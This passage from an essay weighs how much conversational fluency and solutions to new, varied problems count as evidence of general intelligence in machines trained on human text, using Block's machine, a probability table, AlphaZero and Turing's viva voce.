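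Maudlin also says it doesn't matter that Block's machine is too big to exist. That is true when the question is how to define intelligence, but size matters a great deal when the question is whether talking well is evidence of intelligence. A machine that can't exist can't be the explanation for what a real machine says, so Block's example doesn't make it more likely that a real machine talks well without being intelligent.

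A longer conversation adds little evidence of general intelligence if all its questions are of a kind that people often discuss in writing, because the same training could explain all the answers. Ten answers that each independently doubled the odds of general intelligence would multiply those odds by 1,024, but if the same training could explain all ten, the last nine add little to the first. A questioner learns more by asking something that the training text is unlikely to have covered.

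This is why success on new problems with checkable answers holds up better. Suppose a generally intelligent machine would have a 50% chance of solving a varied set of problems that nobody had written about, and that a machine trained on human text but without general intelligence would have a 5% chance. Success is then ten times as likely with general intelligence as without it:

| Evidence | Chance with general intelligence | Chance without | Probability, starting from 10% |
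|---|---|---|---|
| Good talk, no human text in training | 90% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Good talk, trained on human text | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| New, varied problems solved, trained on human text | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Training on human text still makes success more likely without general intelligence, because new problems often resemble old ones, as Erdős problem 728 did. But the text can't supply an answer that nobody has written down, and a confident tone doesn't affect whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof. A solution is also much weaker evidence of general intelligence if a company tried its model on 1,000 different problems and reports the one it solved than if it tried only that one.

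The problems have to be varied as well as new, because a specialised program can solve new problems in its own field. AlphaZero won games that nobody had played before, but it could do nothing except play board games. Conversation is still useful here because it lets a questioner change fields without warning. An examiner who made up new problems during the conversation, in largely unrelated fields, and checked every answer would be giving something close to Turing's *viva voce*. Very few of the interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 over a person had tried anything like this.
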